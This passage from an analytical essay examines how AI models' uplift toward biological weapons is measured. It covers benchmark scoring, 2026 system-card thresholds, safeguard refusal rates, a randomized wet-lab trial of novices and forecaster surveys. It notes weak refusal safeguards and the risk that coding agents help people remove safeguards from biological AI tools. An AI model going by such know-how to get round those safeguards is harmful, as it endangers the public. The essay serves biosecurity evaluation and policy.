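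Their best example of how much a missing detail can matter is the format of the virology test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a version that lists several statements and gives credit only if the model selects every true one and no false ones. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably saturated and hidden the improvement.

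Reed and colleagues also added the missing expert scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. The model beat experts on three of the six tests and may have tied with them on the others. As Reed and colleagues note in a caption, though, the virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test than it did.

### The system cards of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, contains much more of this information. OpenAI gives a threshold for each of four tests related to helping novices, and it now uses SecureBio's stricter method to score the VCT. TroubleshootingBench, the newest of the four, uses unpublished protocols that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work.

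| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test (322 questions) | 31% (about the 80th-percentile expert) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (108) | 54% (80th-percentile expert) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% (expert consensus) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156) | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

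GPT-6 Astra refuses many of these questions, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get an upper limit on what the model can do. This decides the tacit-knowledge result, adding 16 correct answers on 60 questions. If those 16 questions are left out instead, the model scores 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the threshold.

Three of the four scores were above their thresholds, so OpenAI treats the model as High capability as a precaution, though it adds that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It also thinks two of the tests may have saturated and is considering retiring them. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that in July OpenAI had already put all three models of GPT-5.6, the predecessor to GPT-6, in the same category, including the smallest. Another high score on these tests changes little when a company already treats even its small models as dangerous.

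The ProtocolQA result also matters for the dispute over o1. The best evidence for OpenAI's conclusion in 2024 was that o1 scored below the experts on this test. Almost two years later, GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, still falls short of the experts' threshold, and OpenAI doesn't take that as a sign of safety. o1's score is therefore weak evidence that it was unable to help novices.

OpenAI's reporting now resembles STREAM's recommendations in several ways, but this doesn't show that OpenAI adopted the standard. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a July 2026 paper, cites STREAM, which shows little more than that researchers know of it.

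Companies now rely on safeguards, so it matters how well they work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, which scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. After the model's limited release, SecureBio tested its safeguards and found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. It answered 99% of the harmless ones correctly. These figures don't measure how much real harm gets through, but a company that can no longer claim its model lacks dangerous capabilities needs a refusal rate higher than 66%.

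Some developers still argue that their models add little risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates the model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", citing the developer's own benchmarks and outside evaluations.

The leading companies still use inability arguments, but for a more severe danger. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic distinguishes CB-1, meaningful help for someone with basic training to make a known weapon, from CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI likewise keeps GPT-6 Astra below its Critical level because the model missed the thresholds on four tests of biological design. OpenAI describes those thresholds as preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

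Outside reviewers have begun to examine these claims much as Righetti examined the claim about novices. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that this model, a sibling of Fable 5.1, probably falls short of CB-2. But it finds that the judgement depends heavily on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability.

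The reviewers' biggest concern is that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given third parties access to study other risks. Such checks are possible, since SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before release, including a version without trained refusals. Under its published rules, SecureBio discloses any funding it receives, and developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results.

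## What happened when novices were tested in a real laboratory?

In July 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent helped novices. A trial that could supply this kind of evidence was already under way in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, had recruited 153 novices to spend eight weeks in a biology laboratory, about half of them with AI models and the rest with only the internet. Righetti helped design the trial and was one of two senior authors on the resulting paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026.

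### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Both groups could search the internet, and the AI group could also use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

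The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials and equipment they needed. The scientists who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI. The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

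Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet plus AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
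| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

On the main measure, AI made no detectable difference (P = 0.759). If AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

The clearest sign that AI helped was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded more often (P = 0.059), about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the other group (P = 0.025). But the team used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and two-sided tests would roughly double both P values. The team also did not adjust for testing several tasks. The cell-culture result is suggestive, and a repeat could easily find a smaller effect.

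The AI group also tended to get further before failing. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps in a task depend on each other. If more people in one group start a task, that group will usually be ahead at most of the later steps.

### What nine successes can show

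Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

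The team had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. It later calculated that, at the rates it actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that doubling (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) would need more than 300 people in each group, around four times as many as Active Site had.

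The team combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The team chose this analysis only after the trial. Much of the information in it comes from pipetting and cell culture, where many people succeeded, so it is weaker evidence about the hard tasks, which almost nobody completed.

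AI probably didn't raise success on a typical task by more than 2.6 times, according to the paper. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions for mid-2025 models. But a doubling is well within the paper's uncertainty interval, and a government would care about an increase that large.

### Compared with the gold standard

The trial matched Righetti's 2024 "gold standard" in several ways. Novices worked without human help, random assignment isolated the effect of AI, and the virus was harmless. The trial lasted eight weeks, fairly close to the three months he had suggested.

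The trial left out most of what Righetti had proposed to make the task realistic. Participants worked in a fully equipped professional laboratory instead of the garage he had wanted, and they didn't have to find or buy anything. They attempted each task separately rather than as part of one procedure, and the organisers had simplified the cloning. They received hourly pay and a completion bonus, but no large prize. Giving each of the 153 participants the $50,000 budget he had imagined would have cost $7.65 million, four times the cost of the whole trial.

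The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. A well-stocked laboratory makes the work easier than it would be for an attacker, so novices' failure there is reassuring. But a determined attacker could work for longer than 156 hours, study at home and ask people for advice, all of which the trial's rules prevented. Righetti had asked whether each of OpenAI's tests was clearly easier than the real threat. His own trial isn't clearly easier, so its low success rates can't rule out danger.

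Righetti wrote in 2024 that skills involving tacit knowledge often take months to learn alongside experienced scientists. More than half of the internet group mastered cell culture in eight weeks without a teacher, though the researchers had expected it to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Cloning and virus production turned out harder than expected. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, October 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that inexperience is therefore a poor safeguard. The trial gives this argument some support on cell culture and much less on the other core tasks.

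### The Los Alamos pilot and a second look at the transcripts

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where OpenAI had been developing wet-lab tests in 2024, gave a result more favourable to AI. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

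Participants then had a second attempt. The paper reports that, in total, four of five participants with AI and three of five without it succeeded, but its description of who succeeded includes only two without AI. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the totals would be hard to interpret even without this discrepancy.

The pilot is more useful for what its organisers saw. An earlier version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like this should record in detail how people use the model and not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. Active Site's count of only nine successes makes that advice more persuasive. But without a large trial, nobody would know how few novices succeed with the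 internet alone.

No one seems to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models yet, although SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* says follow-up trials are planned. The nearest substitute is a reanalysis of the 2025 data by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where people went wrong in the cloning task.

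Participants could do one early step, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them later succeeded, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. In the reanalysis, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

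Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed in the laboratory anyway. The 29 may also have been more capable than the other participants, in which case 41% is too high for the whole group. Still, bad advice from the models explains part of the weak result, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but measuring how much would require testing people in a laboratory.

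### What forecasters had expected

While the trial was running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of its results. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with AI.

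Superforecasters came closest, predicting that 8% of novices would succeed without AI and 16% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, mostly because they overestimated how well novices would do on their own. But their figures imply that AI would multiply success by only about 1.3, which is near the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters expected it to double. With only 17 virologists in the sample, their accuracy about AI's effect may be luck.

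The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, given how much uncertainty the trial left and how quickly its models went out of date.

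Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters how more alarming results would change their risk estimates. The median rose to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and to 1.3% if 50% succeeded with AI. The forecasters thought such results unlikely. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and only 11% by 2030, though Parry and colleagues point out that AI's benchmark scores have often risen faster than forecasters expected.

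Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, had earlier found that specialists' median risk estimate rose fivefold when they assumed AI had reached certain benchmarks. A fivefold effect in a real laboratory is far stronger evidence than a benchmark result, so it is odd that it only about doubled estimates. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that the exact figures depend heavily on who answers and how the question describes the test. Companies shouldn't base thresholds on these figures without checking how stable they are.

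### Righetti's lessons

In a February 2026 post for METR, where he then worked, Righetti drew five lessons from the trial. Several revise what he wrote in 2024.

Righetti had presented a trial of this kind as the test that could settle the argument, but he now called trials "first among equals" and wrote that it would be a mistake to let them replace other safety tests. A trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well people use it, so it may understate the danger if users improve or somebody builds better tools on top of the model. He added that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate real effects.

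Time was a bigger obstacle than he had suggested in 2024. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He therefore proposed a separate programme of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether quicker benchmark tests were still a good guide. This would work only where a company can reverse a release, for example by tightening safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers. A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. Trial results would also have to come out faster, since Active Site's paper appeared six months after the last session.

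He had also expected cost to be a serious problem. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, compared with his figures of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He now thought skilled staff, especially people who could run the operation, were scarcer than money. He is probably right about a trial of this size, but this one was too small to detect a doubling. Although he says most of the costs are fixed, four times as many participants would need much more laboratory space and supervision.

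The trial covered only one kind of threat, a novice learning laboratory work. Studies of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons will be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success is hard to define. Righetti therefore wanted researchers to start piloting these studies immediately.

His last lesson was that companies should build and try out safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Filters for dangerous answers take months to develop, and early use gives companies time to reduce the number of harmless questions they block. In 2024 he focused on what evidence would justify expensive measures. By 2026 he was distinguishing the decision to prepare a safeguard from the decision to rely on it, and the decision to prepare needs much weaker evidence.

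Righetti again urged people to decide in advance what results should trigger action, and to spend less effort proving current models safe and more on learning to recognise dangerous ones. He still didn't name a threshold. The closest he came was to say that the new baseline would make it easier to interpret a future trial in which AI raised the success rate by, say, 15 percentage points.

### Were these the right people to test?

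Some critics think novices matter less than people who already have some training. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they will benefit from a better model first, and a company that waits for novices to succeed may act years too late. SecureBio also expects that the first people who use AI to cause biological harm will be those who could almost have done so without it.

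One reply is that there are far more novices than trained biologists. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with PhDs would have 0.2 on average. But this assumes that training has nothing to do with intent. Each trained person is also much more likely to succeed.

The critics are right about timing, which is another reason to test people with some laboratory experience alongside beginners. More of them would finish the tasks, so a trial of the same size could detect a smaller effect. Experts differ widely in skill, but each could do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and be compared with themselves.

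Another objection is that the participants used the models badly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph may be the easiest way for a beginner to describe a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Zhang and colleagues had also seen novices use models badly on computer-based tasks, although those with AI still beat the comparison group on seven of eight benchmarks.

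Participants in the trial who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that using the models better wouldn't help, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, and the number of words exchanged with a model is a poor measure of skill in using it.

### What benchmarks are still for

Companies still have reasons to run benchmarks, even if the results can't predict what happens in a laboratory. SecureBio, which makes such tests, responds to this concern by describing a hierarchy of evidence that rises from theoretical arguments to benchmarks and other computer-based tests, then laboratory trials, and finally real incidents. Benchmarks cost much less than trials, a company can run them on every new model before release, and a low score can help to rule out an ability.

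SecureBio also warns that people may take a badly designed trial as evidence of no risk when it couldn't have detected the risk. It proposes using a few good trials to find out which benchmark results correlate with success in the laboratory, then tracking those benchmarks on each new model. The reanalysis of the cloning task is a start, since it identified specific mistakes that a benchmark could test for. But one trial with an uncertain effect can't show which scores predict uplift. That would take several trials with different models, some of which would have to find a clear effect.

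### A route that novice trials miss

Righetti has since argued that coding agents, AI models that write and run software over many steps, create a different kind of risk. Biosecurity researchers used to distinguish between chatbots, which might help novices do what experts can already do, and specialised biological AI models, which might help experts design something worse. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents blur this distinction because they can operate the specialised models for people who lack the skill. They argue that coding agents may also increasingly help people remove those models' safeguards or build new models.

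Righetti and colleagues write that most leading companies test whether their models give out dangerous biological information or help people use existing biological tools, but don't appear to study systematically whether the models help people modify or build such tools. They think a shortage of suitable data may limit what people can do this way, but are uncertain how much. They recommend testing whether models provide this help, controlling access to the most dangerous data, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would work even if safeguards on software failed. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in October 2026, addresses one part of the problem. It describes a benchmark, built with SecureBio, that measures whether agents can recreate published biological tools from limited information.

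A trial like Active Site's wouldn't detect whether a coding agent can help someone design something dangerous, because it measures whether beginners can carry out known procedures by hand. Someone who got that help would still need the manual skill to make the design in a laboratory, but they might be a trained biologist or work with one.
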